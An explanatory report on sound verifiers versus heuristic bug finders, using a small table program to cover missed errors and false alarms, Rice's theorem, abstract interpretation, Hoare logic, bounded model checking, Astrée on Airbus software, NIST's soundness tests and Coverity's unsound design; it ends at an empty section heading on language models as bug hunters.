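# Sound and heuristic program verification, and what counts as evidence that software is safe

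## Programs, specifications and the two ways a tool can be wrong

Program verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove mathematically that a program does what it should and never does what it must not. Bug finding, a more familiar practice, means looking for errors, by hand or with tools, and fixing the ones that turn up. Tools for both jobs often rely on static analysis, which *Static Program Analysis*, a set of lecture notes by Møller and Schwartzbach of Aarhus University, describes as reasoning about a program's behaviour without running it. The tools look alike from the outside, because in either case a programmer submits code and gets back a list of warnings or nothing.

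Sound verifiers and bug finders differ in what a report of no errors establishes. A *sound verifier* is a tool that, under its stated assumptions, never declares a program free of a class of errors when the program contains one, so its report covers every run the program could make. A *bug finder*, or heuristic tool, looks for errors without guaranteeing that it will find them all, so its report covers only what it searched.

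### Safe with respect to what?

A program is safe only with respect to a *specification*, an exact statement of what it must do or must never do. Leslie Lamport's book on the specification language TLA+, in the extract on the publisher's site InformIT, defines a specification more loosely as "a written description of what a system is supposed to do". A program is correct if it agrees with its specification, so the same code can be correct under one specification and incorrect under another.

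Programmers often write a specification as a contract between a piece of code and whatever calls it. Eiffel Software's *Building bug-free O-O software* gives the example of a routine that inserts an element into a table of limited capacity. The caller must ensure that the table is not full and the key is not an empty string (the *precondition*). When the routine finishes, the table must contain the new element, stored under that key (the *postcondition*). The routine has to meet the postcondition only if the caller has met the precondition.

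The example also shows how easily a specification goes wrong. The English version requires that the table is not full, but the formal version requires `count <= capacity`, which a full table satisfies. It should have been `count < capacity`. As written, a caller may insert into a full table and push the count past the capacity, which another line of the same specification forbids. An error in the specification is different from an error in the program, and a tool that checks the program against the specification takes the specification as given.

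### A small program and two variants

Here is a program small enough to check by eye. It uses a table with ten entries, `table[0]` to `table[9]`.

```
read n
if n > 10 then n := 10
sum := 0
i := 0
while i < n do
    sum := sum + table[i]
    i := i + 1
```

The specification is that the program reads the table only at indexes from 0 to 9. In a language such as C, a read at `table[10]` would fetch whatever is stored next to the table in memory, or crash the program.

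The program meets this specification. After the second line, n is at most 10. The loop body runs only while i is less than n, and i starts at 0 and only grows, so i is always between 0 and 9 there. If the user types a negative number, the loop body never runs and the program never accesses the table.

The specification is so weak that a program that ignores the table and always returns 0 meets it. So does a program that adds up the wrong entries, as long as they are in the table. Anyone who cares about the value of `sum` needs a further specification.

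The *rare-error variant* changes one line:

```
if n > 10 and n ≠ 1000003 then n := 10
```

Now the limit applies to every large number except 1,000,003. On that input the loop runs on to `table[1000002]`, reading outside the table 999,993 times unless something stops it sooner. If n is a 32-bit integer, this is one of about 4.3 billion possible inputs, so almost nobody would trigger the error by accident.

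The *division variant* does a different job, and its specification is that the program never divides by zero:

```
read x
if x ≠ 0 then y := 100 / x
```

This is correct. But suppose an analyser records only the lowest and highest possible values of each variable, a simple form of abstract interpretation. Before the test, x can be anything from about minus 2.1 billion to plus 2.1 billion. The test excludes 0, but 0 is in the middle of that range, so the lowest and highest values don't change. The recorded range still includes 0 at the division, so the analyser issues a warning.

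### Missed errors and false alarms

The two variants lead to opposite mistakes. A tool that tries a few thousand inputs on the rare-error variant will most likely find nothing, resulting in a *missed error*, a real error that the tool does not report. The range-keeping analyser raises a *false alarm* on the division variant, a report of an error that cannot occur. A tool can also be right in two ways, so there are four cases.

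| | The error can occur | The error cannot occur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Tool reports an error** | Caught error | False alarm (false positive) |
| **Tool reports no error** | Missed error (false negative) | Correct program, rightly passed |

The terms in brackets come from the theory of classification, and *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (2024) uses them in the same table. Bertrand Meyer, a software engineer and emeritus professor at ETH Zurich, would rather drop them. In *Soundness and Completeness*, he points out that "positive" can mean either "has an error" or "is fine", depending on what someone thinks the tool is checking for. Under the second meaning, a missed error is a false positive instead of a false negative. The terms "missed error" and "false alarm" avoid this ambiguity.

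The table also applies to individual places in a program. The US standards agency NIST, which ran a public comparison of analysis tools, counts by *site*, a place in the code where a given fault might occur. In NIST's *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*, every access to a buffer in a C program is a site for buffer overflow. The table program has one such site, the expression `table[i]`. A large program has many, and a tool can be right about most of them and wrong about a few.

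### Why no tool avoids every mistake

For these two programs, some tools can catch the rare error without flagging the division, but no tool can avoid both missed errors and false alarms on every program. The reason goes back to the *halting problem*, which is to decide, given a program and its input, whether the program ever finishes.

The argument that no procedure solves the halting problem is short. Kalhauge, in *Introduction*, the opening lecture of a course at the Technical University of Denmark, supposes that somebody has written a function `does_halt`, which always answers correctly, and then puts it inside a program `main`:

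```
while does_halt(main) do print "Running"
```

If `does_halt` returns that `main` finishes, `main` loops forever. If it returns that `main` runs forever, `main` stops at once. Both results are wrong, so no version of `does_halt` can be right for every program.

This also applies to the index specification. For any program Q and input, where Q has its own memory and never touches the table, we can build a new program that runs Q on that input and then reads `table[10]`. The new program breaks the specification exactly when Q halts, so a perfect checker for table indices could determine whether any program halts. Since that is impossible, no perfect index checker can exist. Lecture slides from the National Technical University of Athens (NTUA) use the same argument for the question of whether a variable always keeps the same value. Their example sets x to 17, runs some machine, and sets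 x to 18 if the machine stops.

*Rice's theorem* is the general result that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text alone, such as whether the code contains a division sign, which are easy to check.

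The proof follows the same pattern. For any non-trivial property, we can assume that a program which runs forever and does nothing lacks it, because otherwise we can work with the opposite property. Since the property is non-trivial, some program B has it. We can then build the program "run Q, then behave like B". If Q finishes, the new program behaves like B and has the property. If Q never finishes, the new program behaves like the one that does nothing, and lacks the property. A decision procedure for the property would again solve the halting problem.

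Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stated the result for the sets of numbers that a function can generate, so strictly it covers what a program computes and not what it does along the way, such as reading `table[10]` and discarding the value. The direct construction with Q is useful because it gives the same conclusion for table indices without going through outputs.

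Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a tool could list every state the machine can be in. This doesn't help much, because even a single kilobyte of memory has 2<sup>8192</sup> possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

According to the NTUA slides, a perfect analyser would miss no errors, raise no false alarms and always give an answer. Rice's result rules out such an analyser, so a fully automatic tool that accepts every program must miss some errors, raise some false alarms or sometimes give no answer. Giving no answer includes running forever, giving up after an hour and printing "don't know". A team that treats "don't know" as "not yet shown safe" loses some time, but a team that treats it as a pass may miss an error.

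### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs. Rice added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". The argument above that the table program stays within its table is one example. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) argues that program analysis mostly happens in quite specific contexts, where the general limits may never matter in practice.

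One of the two main ways people get around the limit is to restrict the programs. A type checker is the part of a compiler that rejects code which mixes up numbers, text and functions. It is sound and always gives an answer, but it also rejects some harmless programs. *Software is infrastructure* gives the example of a function that applies its argument to itself. Programmers work around this by writing the code differently.

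Users can also help the tool. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) concludes that users must do more than write the specification, because no prover can verify all programs automatically. In practice, for each loop whose number of passes is not fixed in advance, the user supplies a *loop invariant*, a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass through it. The paper reports that non-experts find these invariants hard to write.

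The designer of a tool that must run unaided on arbitrary code has to choose which kind of mistake it will make. Meyer notes that the extremes are trivial, since a tool can miss no errors by rejecting every program, or raise no false alarms by accepting every program. Between these extremes, a designer can usually reduce missed errors by tolerating more false alarms.

Sources disagree somewhat about whether missed errors or false alarms are worse. Meyer holds that missed errors do more damage, and calls soundness essential. *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* puts few false alarms first for a practical bug finder, because otherwise developers stop taking the reports seriously. Meyer largely accepts this, writing that "false alarms kill an analyzer" because people are thrilled by the first run but give up when later ones bury the useful warnings. These positions mostly reflect different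 jobs. A tool that lists ten real bugs and misses fifty works well for a developer who wants ten bugs to fix this week, but someone who has to say that no bugs of this kind remain cannot rely on it when it reports none.

### Two meanings of "sound"

The word *sound* comes from logic, where a deductive system is sound if it proves only valid arguments, as Xie, Naik and colleagues explain in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*. Applied to software tools, this definition has opposite consequences for provers and bug finders. A prover concludes that a program has no error of a given kind, so a sound prover never passes a program that contains one. A bug finder concludes that a program does contain an error, so it is sound if every bug it reports is real, however many it misses. The blog post *A sound bug finder is an unsound correctness prover* takes its title from this difference.

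In practice, the meaning of "sound" varies. In the abstract of a 2016 talk at the software conference SPLASH, Yannis Smaragdakis says that a dynamic analysis, which runs the program, counts as sound if it warns only of true bugs, while a static analysis counts as sound if it catches all bugs. Xie and colleagues apply "sound" even to bug detection systems, to mean that they detect all possible errors of a certain class. NIST calls a tool sound if every finding it gives is correct, whether the finding is "buggy" or "not buggy", but the tool need not give a finding for every site. A sound tool by NIST's definition can therefore miss a real error, so the absence of a finding for a site doesn't mean the site is free of bugs.

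Meyer's definitions are the easiest to remember: an analysis is sound if it reports all errors, and complete if it reports only errors. A reader of Meyer's own website objected that he had them backwards, since in logic soundness means proving *only* true things. Meyer's reply is a short derivation. Let "proved" mean that the analyser passes the program, and "true" mean that the program has no error. Then:

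- Soundness: passed ⇒ no error, which is the same as error ⇒ reported.
- Completeness: no error ⇒ passed, which is the same as reported ⇒ error.

A sound analyser passes only good programs, which means it reports all bad ones. Meyer adds that somebody must first decide what counts as an error. Suppose an analyser wrongly classifies a piece of code as unreachable. In a style checker, this is a false alarm, so the checker is incomplete. In a compiler that deletes unreachable code to save space, the same mistake removes code the program needs, so the compiler is unsound.

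From here on, this report uses "sound" in Meyer's sense, relative to a specification and stated assumptions. A sound tool never declares a program free of a class of errors when the program contains such an error, but it may raise false alarms or return "don't know". This report uses "reports only real errors", rather than "sound", for a bug finder whose findings are all genuine. "Complete" here means free of false alarms, but NIST uses it to mean producing a finding for every site, and *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View* (Monniaux, 2022) discusses several further definitions.

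The assumptions matter because few tools handle all of a real programming language. Developers build analysers in stages, and an early version may skip exceptions or reflection (code that inspects and alters itself while running). Researchers half-jokingly call a tool "soundy" if it is sound apart from such gaps. A tool can also give many warnings without being sound. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) observes that an analysis can raise false alarms about runs that never happen and still miss some that do.

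Language models now also give verdicts on code. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it answers a question about a program by generating a reply piece by piece. It can answer "safe" without checking every possible run of the program, so its answer may be right but has no built-in guarantee against missed errors or false alarms.

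## How a sound verifier proves that errors are absent

Even the small table program has billions of possible inputs, and larger programs have far more possible runs than any tool could examine one at a time. A sound verifier instead checks an *over-approximation*, a set of behaviours that contains everything the program can do and perhaps more. If nothing in this set breaks the specification, no real run does. If something does break it, the verifier raises an alarm, which may be false because the program may be unable to behave that way.

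*Abstract interpretation*, which Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, is a general method for computing over-approximations. The analyser works through the program using descriptions of sets of values instead of actual values. The type of description it uses is called the *abstract domain*. One of the simplest is the interval domain, which gives a lower and upper bound for each variable.

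### Interval analysis of the table program

After `read n`, n can be any 32-bit integer. If n is greater than 10, the next line sets it to 10. Otherwise, n is already 10 or less. The analyser merges the values of n from both cases into the smallest interval that contains them all, which is "10 or less". The program then sets i to 0.

The loop is harder to analyse because the number of passes isn't known in advance. After one pass i is 1, so at the loop test i can be 0 or 1. After another pass it can be 0, 1 or 2. Continuing like this would work here, but a loop with a million passes would take a million rounds, and for some loops the analysis would never finish. So after a few rounds the analyser applies *widening*. Since the upper end keeps growing, it drops the upper limit and uses "0 or more" as a provisional range for i.

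The analyser then checks the guess. The loop body runs only if i < n, and n is at most 10, so the test narrows i from "0 or more" to "0 to 9". Adding 1 gives "1 to 10". Including the starting value 0 gives "0 to 10", which lies inside "0 or more". The guess therefore holds every time the program reaches the loop test, which makes it a loop invariant.

| Point in the program | Range of n | Range of i |
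| --- | --- | --- |
| After `read n` | any 32-bit integer | not yet set |
| After the limit | 10 or less | not yet set |
| Just before the loop | 10 or less | 0 |
| At the loop test, after widening | 10 or less | 0 or more |
| At `table[i]` | 1 to 10 | 0 to 9 |
| After `i := i + 1` | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 |

The program reads the table in only one place, where the index is between 0 and 9, so the analyser raises no alarm and has proved the specification. The analysis gives almost no information about `sum`. If the table entries can be any integers, `sum` can have any value too, and an analyser that also checks for overflow would raise an alarm at the addition.

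In the rare-error variant, n keeps its value if that value is at most 10 or exactly 1,000,003. The smallest interval that contains all these values is "1,000,003 or less". Inside the loop i may then reach 1,000,002, well past the end of the table, so the analyser correctly raises an alarm without having to try the one bad input, as a tester would. But the interval also contains values that n cannot have at that point, such as 500. The alarm gives only a place and a range, so the programmer still has to work out that 1,000,003 triggers the error.

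The division variant raises a false alarm for the same reason. An interval includes every value between its endpoints, so the test x ≠ 0 cannot remove 0 from a range such as -5 to 5. If x had been between 0 and 5, the test would have cut the interval to 1 to 5 and there would be no alarm.

A richer domain solves the problem, such as one that also records whether a variable can be negative, zero or positive. The C analyser Frama-C has an option for this, and NIST found that using the option handled guarded divisions much more precisely than the default setting.

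### The condition that makes the analysis sound

To trust an analyser that never looks at individual runs, one needs to know that its descriptions never leave out a real state of the program. The condition for this is short. Let *a* be a description, such as "i is 0 to 9", and let γ(*a*) be the set of all real states that fit it. Let *f* be the actual effect of an instruction on a set of states, and *f*♯ the analyser's rule for the same instruction. The rule is sound if, for every *a*,

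*f*(γ(*a*)) ⊆ γ(*f*♯(*a*)).

An analyser's rule for an instruction is sound if, for every real state that fits the old description, the result of running the instruction fits the new description. For `i := i + 1` and "0 to 9", the real results are 1 to 10. A rule that returns "1 to 10" is sound and exact, and a rule that returns "1 to 100" is sound but may cause false alarms. A rule that returns "1 to 9" is unsound because it leaves out 10.

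If the rules for two instructions each meet the condition, applying one rule after the other meets it too. The designers can therefore prove the condition once for each kind of instruction, and it will hold for every program built from them. For a loop, the analyser needs a description that another pass through the loop doesn't enlarge, and the check on "0 or more" showed that it had one.

The condition applies to what the machine actually does, which makes decimal numbers difficult because computers round them. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues point out in *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* that treating rounded numbers as exact would make the analysis unsound. Their analyser computes (x + y) + z as the exact sum plus two error terms, one for each addition, and allows for the largest possible error in each.

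### Hoare triples and loop invariants

Interval analysis finds loop invariants automatically, but only those that intervals can express. *Deductive verification* can use any invariant its logic can express, but a person usually has to supply it. In *How can we reason about software?*, Leroy (2021) traces deductive verification to papers by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969.

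The basic statement of Hoare logic is the *Hoare triple*, {P} S {Q}. It means that if P is true before the program S runs, and S finishes, then Q is true afterwards. (Hoare originally wrote P {Q} R, with the program in the middle, according to a summary from Queen's University.) Each kind of instruction has a proof rule. For an assignment, we take the condition we want afterwards and substitute the new value for the variable. To have i ≤ 10 after `i := i + 1`, we need i + 1 ≤ 10 before it.

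The rule for loops, which the slides in UC Santa Barbara's *Hoare's Axiomatic Semantics* call the rule of iteration, is:

if {P and B} S {P}, then {P} while B do S {P and not B}.

Here P is the loop invariant and B is the loop test. For the table program, we can take P to be "i ≥ 0 and n ≤ 10" and check that:

- P is true before the loop, since the program has limited n to 10 and set i to 0.
- If P is true and i < n, then P is still true after the pass, since i has only grown by 1 and n hasn't changed.
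- P and i < n together imply 0 ≤ i ≤ 9, so the program reads inside the table.

This proves the same thing as the interval analysis. But deductive verification can also prove that the program computes the right total, which would rule out a program that always returns 0. For n ≥ 0, we add to the invariant that i ≤ n and that `sum` is the total of the first i entries. When the loop ends, i is no longer less than n, so i = n and `sum` is the total of the first n entries. A proof for 32-bit arithmetic would also have to show that the additions don't overflow.

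The invariant has to be true and also strong enough to prove the result. In an example from the Santa Barbara slides, a loop computes a factorial by counting X up to N, with the invariant "Y = X! and X ≤ N". The condition "Y = X!" alone would still be an invariant, but it would not prove that Y = N! at the end, because it doesn't rule out X having gone past N.

The loop rule covers only loops that finish. According to the course notes for the University of Scranton's *SE 504 Formal Methods and Models*, proving that a loop finishes requires a whole number that is positive whenever the loop body runs and decreases with every pass. In the table program, n - i meets both conditions.

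The proof of the rare-error variant fails at the first check, because n may be 1,000,003 when the loop starts. But a proof can also fail when the program has no error. The correct program's proof would fail if somebody had mistakenly written "n ≤ 8" in the invariant.

### When model checking is a proof

*Model checking* in its basic form visits every state that a program, or a simplified model of it, can reach. If it visits them all and finds no violation, it has proved that the specification holds. If it finds a state that violates the specification, the path to that state is a *counterexample*, a concrete run on which the program breaks its specification. The method works only if there are few enough states to visit.

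*Bounded model checking* checks only runs up to a chosen length. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, the tool replaces each loop with k copies of its body, each inside an `if` that repeats the loop test. It then translates the program into a logical formula that is true exactly when some input causes a violation, and a solver searches for such an input. Any input it finds is a counterexample. If none exists, the program has no violation in the first k passes, but this does not prove that longer runs are safe. Kroening and Tautschnig's *CBMC* describes their C model checker as verifying programs "under a given loop unwinding bound".

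An extra check can turn the bounded result into a proof. After the last copy of the loop body, the tool checks that the loop test must be false. Diffblue's *CProver manual* calls this check an *unwinding assertion*. If it holds for all inputs, no run needs more than k passes, so the search has covered every run.

| Program | Copies of the loop | Bad table read found? | Unwinding assertion | Result |
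| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 5 | No | Fails, e.g. for n = 6 | No proof |
| Original | 10 | No | Holds | Proof |
| Rare-error variant | 10 | No | Fails for n = 1,000,003 | No proof |
| Rare-error variant | 11 | Yes, `table[10]` | Fails for n = 1,000,003 | Counterexample |

With ten copies and no unwinding assertion, the correct program and the faulty one would get the same clean report. With eleven copies the solver finds the input 1,000,003.

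Sometimes the tool can work out the number of copies by itself. CBMC's *Loop unwinding* contrasts a loop over a ten-entry array, where this works, with a loop whose limit is an unknown variable, where the user has to help. For some loops, no practical number of copies is enough. Gadelha's *Handling Loops in Bounded Model Checking of C Programs via k-Induction* discusses a loop that counts an arbitrary number down to zero, for which the unwinding assertion fails unless k, the number of copies, is enormous. The paper proposes *k-induction*, which adds a proof that if k passes in a row are free of violations, the next one must be too. Together with a bounded check of the first k passes, this covers runs of any length.

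### Astrée and the Airbus flight-control programs

Astrée, an analyser for C programs based on abstract interpretation, is the best-known sound verifier used on large industrial software. It looks for *run-time errors*, such as reading outside an array, dividing by zero, or computing a number too large for its variable. One such error, an arithmetic overflow, caused the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket (IEEE Control Systems Society, 2019).

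Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, set out to make false alarms rare enough for the results to be usable. They estimated that if 5% of the checked operations in a program of a few hundred thousand lines raised false alarms, checking them by hand would take several person-years. They chose a family of programs that all repeat the same cycle: read the inputs, compute, write the outputs, and wait for the next clock tick. Their main test program had 132,000 lines of C. They started from a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume that nearly every alarm was false.

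The initial analyser raised 1,200 false alarms on the main program. The team traced alarms to where the analysis had lost information and improved the analyser there. This reduced the false alarms to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program.

Many of the improvements were new abstract domains. One handles digital filters, which smooth a signal by combining each new input with earlier results. If we plot two successive filter values as a point, every step rotates and slightly shrinks the region where the point can be. As Cousot and colleagues explain, the corners of a rotated rectangle stick out of the original, so interval bounds never stabilize. An ellipse of the right shape contains its rotated copy, so it gives a stable bound.

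The bounds don't need to be tight. In another example, a variable that actually stays between -128 and 128 gets the range -261 to 261, which is about twice as wide as necessary but still narrow enough to rule out an overflow.

By November 2003, Astrée had proved that the 132,000-line primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors, according to ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. The analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes. Cousot and colleagues later reported zero false alarms on programs of 70,000, 226,000 and 400,000 lines, the largest of which took just under 12 hours to analyze. The IEEE Control Systems Society reports that analyzing the A380's control code took 14 hours and produced no false alarms.

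These figures come mostly from the tool's developers, but two Airbus engineers, Souyris and Delmas, described their own experience with it in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*. Their first run on a control program of about 200,000 lines gave 467 alarms. Tuning the widening reduced this to 327, though the developers first had to add a new option to the tool. Many of the remaining alarms came from a function that divides by the difference between neighbouring entries of a table. The entries always increase, so the difference is never zero, but the analyser had merged all the positions in the table and lost this information. Setting it to treat each position separately left 11 alarms, and the engineers eventually eliminated all the false alarms.

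Some of the last alarms were real. *Astrée*, a companion paper by Delmas and Souyris, gives an example in which the program checks that two inputs are both at least 25 and then divides by their sum. The sum can still be zero, because the inputs come from outside the program and can change before it reads them again for the division. A person reading the code could easily miss this.

The engineers had to investigate every alarm, because one alarm can hide another. Once Astrée has reported that an operation may fail, it goes on to analyse only the runs where the operation succeeds. In their example, a write outside an array might set a neighbouring variable to zero, and a later line divides by that variable. Astrée warns only about the write, so somebody who wrongly dismisses that alarm gets no warning about the division.

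The low alarm counts apply to the kind of program Astrée was designed for. The version that Cousot and colleagues describe excludes dynamic memory allocation and unbounded recursion, which are common in ordinary C programs. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) reports success on Airbus code of up to a million lines, but acknowledges that Astrée cannot analyse most C programs precisely and efficiently. Researchers built a successor, AstréeA, for a 1.6-million-line Airbus program that runs several tasks at once. After four years it could analyse the whole program, "albeit with many alarms", according to *INS*, the French research agency ANR's project page.

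### How NIST tested two sound analysers

A mathematical argument that an analyser is sound doesn't show that the software people install is free of mistakes, so an outside test is useful. NIST's Ockham criteria, which it named after William of Ockham, set three requirements:

1. The tool's makers claim that it is sound.
2. For at least one type of error and one test case, it gives a definite finding for at least 75% of the sites where that error could occur.
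3. It gives no incorrect findings. A single one disqualifies it.

NIST applied these criteria to Astrée and to Frama-C with its value-analysis plug-in, Eva. It ran both tools on Juliet 1.3, a collection of small artificial programs with deliberate bugs. Each program has a "bad" function containing the bug and one or more "good" functions with the bug fixed. NIST compiled a list of the known bugs and checked whether each tool warned about every one. False alarms didn't count against a tool.

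| | Astrée | Frama-C with Eva |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups of test cases | 28 | 24 |
| Known buggy sites considered | 18,954 | 18,826 |
| Warnings processed | 36,316 | 42,056 |
| Buggy sites missed in the final comparison | 0 | 0 |

NIST concluded that both tools satisfied the criteria. The first comparison for each type of error usually produced thousands of mismatches, which took a lot of work to resolve. Many were mistakes in NIST's own list. For instance, it lacked 576 integer overflows and still included 72 bugs that had already been fixed. Where a program released the same piece of memory twice, the list marked the first release as the error instead of the second. Frama-C's warnings also exposed 38 test cases whose "good" code was wrong because it called a function meant for a smaller type of integer. If a bug finder had reported nothing at these places, NIST would have had no reason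 to check its list, because such tools are expected to miss errors.

Other mismatches came from the setup. Astrée initially missed 54 places where a program prints text that lacks its end marker, which makes the printing function read past the end of the buffer. Astrée is sound, but it missed these errors because the analysis relied on a false assumption: its stand-in for the C function `printf` did nothing. When NIST replaced the stand-in with one that reads the text to its end, all 54 alarms appeared.

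The test is therefore weaker evidence than a score of zero in almost 19,000 suggests. NIST adjusted settings and library models after seeing mismatches, with advice from the tools' makers, and excluded cases that a tool didn't support. The rules allowed this, and NIST documented the changes. NIST also couldn't calculate whether the tools met the 75% criterion, because it had decided that counting all the sites was too much work. It assumed that they would pass because they produced thousands of warnings, but a useless tool that warned about every line would also produce thousands. The Airbus results are better evidence that Astrée can avoid false alarms.

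### The claim a sound verifier supports

When a sound verifier succeeds, its result supports a claim of the form "under these assumptions, no run of this program violates this property". For the table program, the claim is that if the table has ten entries and the machine carries out the code as written, no value of n makes the program read outside the table. The claim doesn't cover a version with a nine-entry table.

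Proofs about real software need a longer list of assumptions. Delmas and Souyris had to give Astrée a range for every outside input and a maximum running time of 3,600,000 clock ticks, which is ten hours if a tick lasts 10 milliseconds. They also specified that the sine function returns values between -1 and 1, and they rewrote some assembly-language functions in C or removed them. If a sensor delivers a value outside its stated range, the proof no longer applies.

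Some assumptions come from the tool itself. Claire Dross and Boris Yakobowski of the software company AdaCore explain in Electronic Design's *What's the Difference Between Sound and Unsound Static Analysis?* (2018) that most analysers check the source code rather than the finished executable, so a compiler bug could introduce an error that the proof doesn't cover. A tool may also assume that a call to an unknown function doesn't change the program's variables. Sound tools usually list such assumptions so that people can check them by other means.

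Souyris and Delmas write that a proof that a program has no run-time errors is "obviously not a proof that this program is safe". A flight-control program could avoid every overflow and division by zero and still move the rudder the wrong way.

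## What a bug finder shows, and what it means when it finds nothing

A sound verifier has to account for every run of a program, but a bug finder needs only one bad run to prove that an error exists. In the rare-error variant of the table program, the input 1,000,003 produces such a run. Anyone who doubts the bug report can enter that number, log each table index, and see the program go past the end of the table. The run proves the error whether the input came from a careful analysis, a language model or a lucky guess.

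When a bug finder finds nothing, the program may be free of errors, or the search may have missed an input that triggers an error, or tried such an input without detecting the error. How reassuring the result is depends on how likely the search was to find an error if there was one, and that depends on how the tool works.

### Fuzzing

*Fuzzing* means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. The simplest fuzzers choose inputs at random. Coverage-guided fuzzers record which parts of the code each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach new code, and make small changes to them to try to reach more.

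A fuzzer that tries a million random 32-bit integers on the rare-error variant has about a 1,000,000 / 2<sup>32</sup>, or 0.023%, chance of trying 1,000,003. It would need about 3 billion tries for an even chance of finding the error. Recording which lines have run doesn't help here, because the input 20 makes the program run every line without causing the error. Some fuzzers also copy constants from comparisons in the code and try them as inputs. Such a fuzzer would find this error almost at once.

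Fuzzing can also miss bugs in real software. A fuzzer's inputs reach the code under test through a small program called a fuzz target. Google (2024) described a vulnerability that had probably existed for two decades and that no existing fuzz target could have reached. In the library cJSON, a new AI-written target exposed a vulnerability in a function that already had a human-written target.

A fuzzer also needs an *oracle*, a way to tell that a run has gone wrong. A crash is easy to recognise, but a bad read such as `table[10]` doesn't always cause one, so developers often compile the program with extra checks that stop it when it makes a bad memory access.

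Wrong answers are harder to catch than crashes. In *Finding Bugs* (2026), the blogger matklad gives an example from a Rust library for regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. Given the pattern `.abb|b` and the text `zabb`, an older version of the library returned `b` without crashing, when it should have returned the whole text. Testers can catch such errors by comparing the result with a known right answer, for instance one from a slower, simpler version of the algorithm. A small fuzzer written by matklad found this bug and another in the same version. Matklad admits that this is weak evidence for fuzzing in general, because matklad knew which bug to aim for.

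### Incorrectness logic

Peter O'Hearn, a computer scientist at University College London, developed *incorrectness logic* to prove that a bad run exists without executing it. Le, Raad and colleagues describe it as the dual of Hoare logic in *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*. A Hoare triple, {P} S {Q}, means that any run of S from a state satisfying P ends in a state satisfying Q, if it terminates. An incorrectness triple, [P] S [Q], means that every state satisfying Q can be reached by running S from some state satisfying P.

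Let S be the first two lines of the rare-error variant, which read n and apply the limit. The Hoare triple {true} S {n ≤ 1000003} is correct, even though it allows n = 500, a value n cannot have after those lines. In incorrectness logic, [true] S [n = 500] is false, because the program would have replaced 500 with 10. But [true] S [n = 1000003] is correct, because a user can type that number. When a triple in incorrectness logic is correct, the program can reach every state in its conclusion, so a bad state there is a real error.

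The logic also lets an analyser save work, because an incorrectness triple stays correct if we shrink Q, whereas a Hoare triple stays correct if we enlarge it, which is how over-approximation works. The analyser can therefore drop paths when time is short, keep only n = 1000003, and follow that case through eleven passes of the loop to `table[10]`. If it finds no error on the paths it kept, that result gives no information about the paths it dropped.

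Researchers had used incorrectness logic mainly to explain existing tools, and Le and colleagues set out to show that it could also be used to build new ones.

### Why Coverity chose to miss errors

Most commercial static analysers give neither kind of proof. Coverity, which began selling a research bug finder in 2002, built its tool around rules that are easy to recognise in source code. For example, to check that a program releases every lock it acquires, the tool looks for a path that contains `lock()` but no `unlock()`.

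Some of the rules a bug finder checks come from the code itself. *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, by Engler, Chen and colleagues, describes how to infer what programmers believed from what they wrote. If programmers follow one function call with another 999 times out of 1,000, the remaining case is probably a mistake. Contradictions are stronger evidence. If a function uses a pointer (a memory address) and then checks whether it is null (points to nothing), either the check is unnecessary or the earlier use is dangerous. The analyser can report the contradiction without determining which. But if programmers make the same mistake everywhere, there is no contradiction, and this method finds nothing.

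*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, the company's account of its first years, explains why the company gave up soundness. It wanted to check millions of lines of code with little setup and find as many serious errors as possible with few false alarms. Because the developers didn't have to cover everything, they could start with the easiest cases, ignore constructs that produced many false alarms, and skip whole functions or files that were hard to analyse.

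There were also business reasons for this. In a typical sales trial, an engineer ran the tool on code it had never processed before and presented the results a few hours later, with no time to pick out the good reports. Users tended to dismiss confusing messages as false. By December 2009, about 700 customers had licensed the product, and together they had more than a billion lines of code.

The same article calls "No Check = No Bug" the fundamental law of bug finding. One shared file with a non-standard construct could make the tool reject every file that included it, so a report with no errors might mean that the tool had analysed no code. The developers found that a reasonable tool always finds bugs in a large, previously unchecked system, so when theirs found none, they first suspected a mistake in the setup.

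Xie and colleagues defend unsound tools by weighing the harm from missed errors, the computing time, and the hours that users spend on the tool. They argue that nobody can say whether soundness is worthwhile without estimating all three for a particular use. They expected unsound tools to come first in almost every field, and sound ones to follow where soundness takes little extra computing or user time, or where a single missed error could be catastrophic. Astrée's use at Airbus fits their prediction about sound tools. They also note that people sometimes switch off part of a sound analysis to get fewer false alarms, which makes it unsound.

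Like Coverity's reasons, this supports using unsound tools to find bugs, not relying on them when they report none.

According to the manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness*, nearly everyone has made the same choice as Coverity. Every realistic whole-program analyser its signatories knew of was deliberately unsound in some way. These tools usually soundly over-approximate the common parts of a language but leave out parts that would make the analysis too imprecise. The standard example is JavaScript's `eval`, which runs text as code. A sound analyser that doesn't know the text would have to assume it could do anything. In practice, an analyser may treat `eval` as doing nothing.

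Few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval` entirely, so this assumption is often false. Astrée avoids the problem by restricting the programs it accepts, but the manifesto is about tools for ordinary programs in mainstream languages. It allows gaps, but asks tool developers to state them clearly and to compare the analysis with what programs do when they run. A clean report then means something definite, such as "no errors of this kind, provided that `eval` does nothing", and someone can check whether the program meets the condition.

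### Language models as bug hunters

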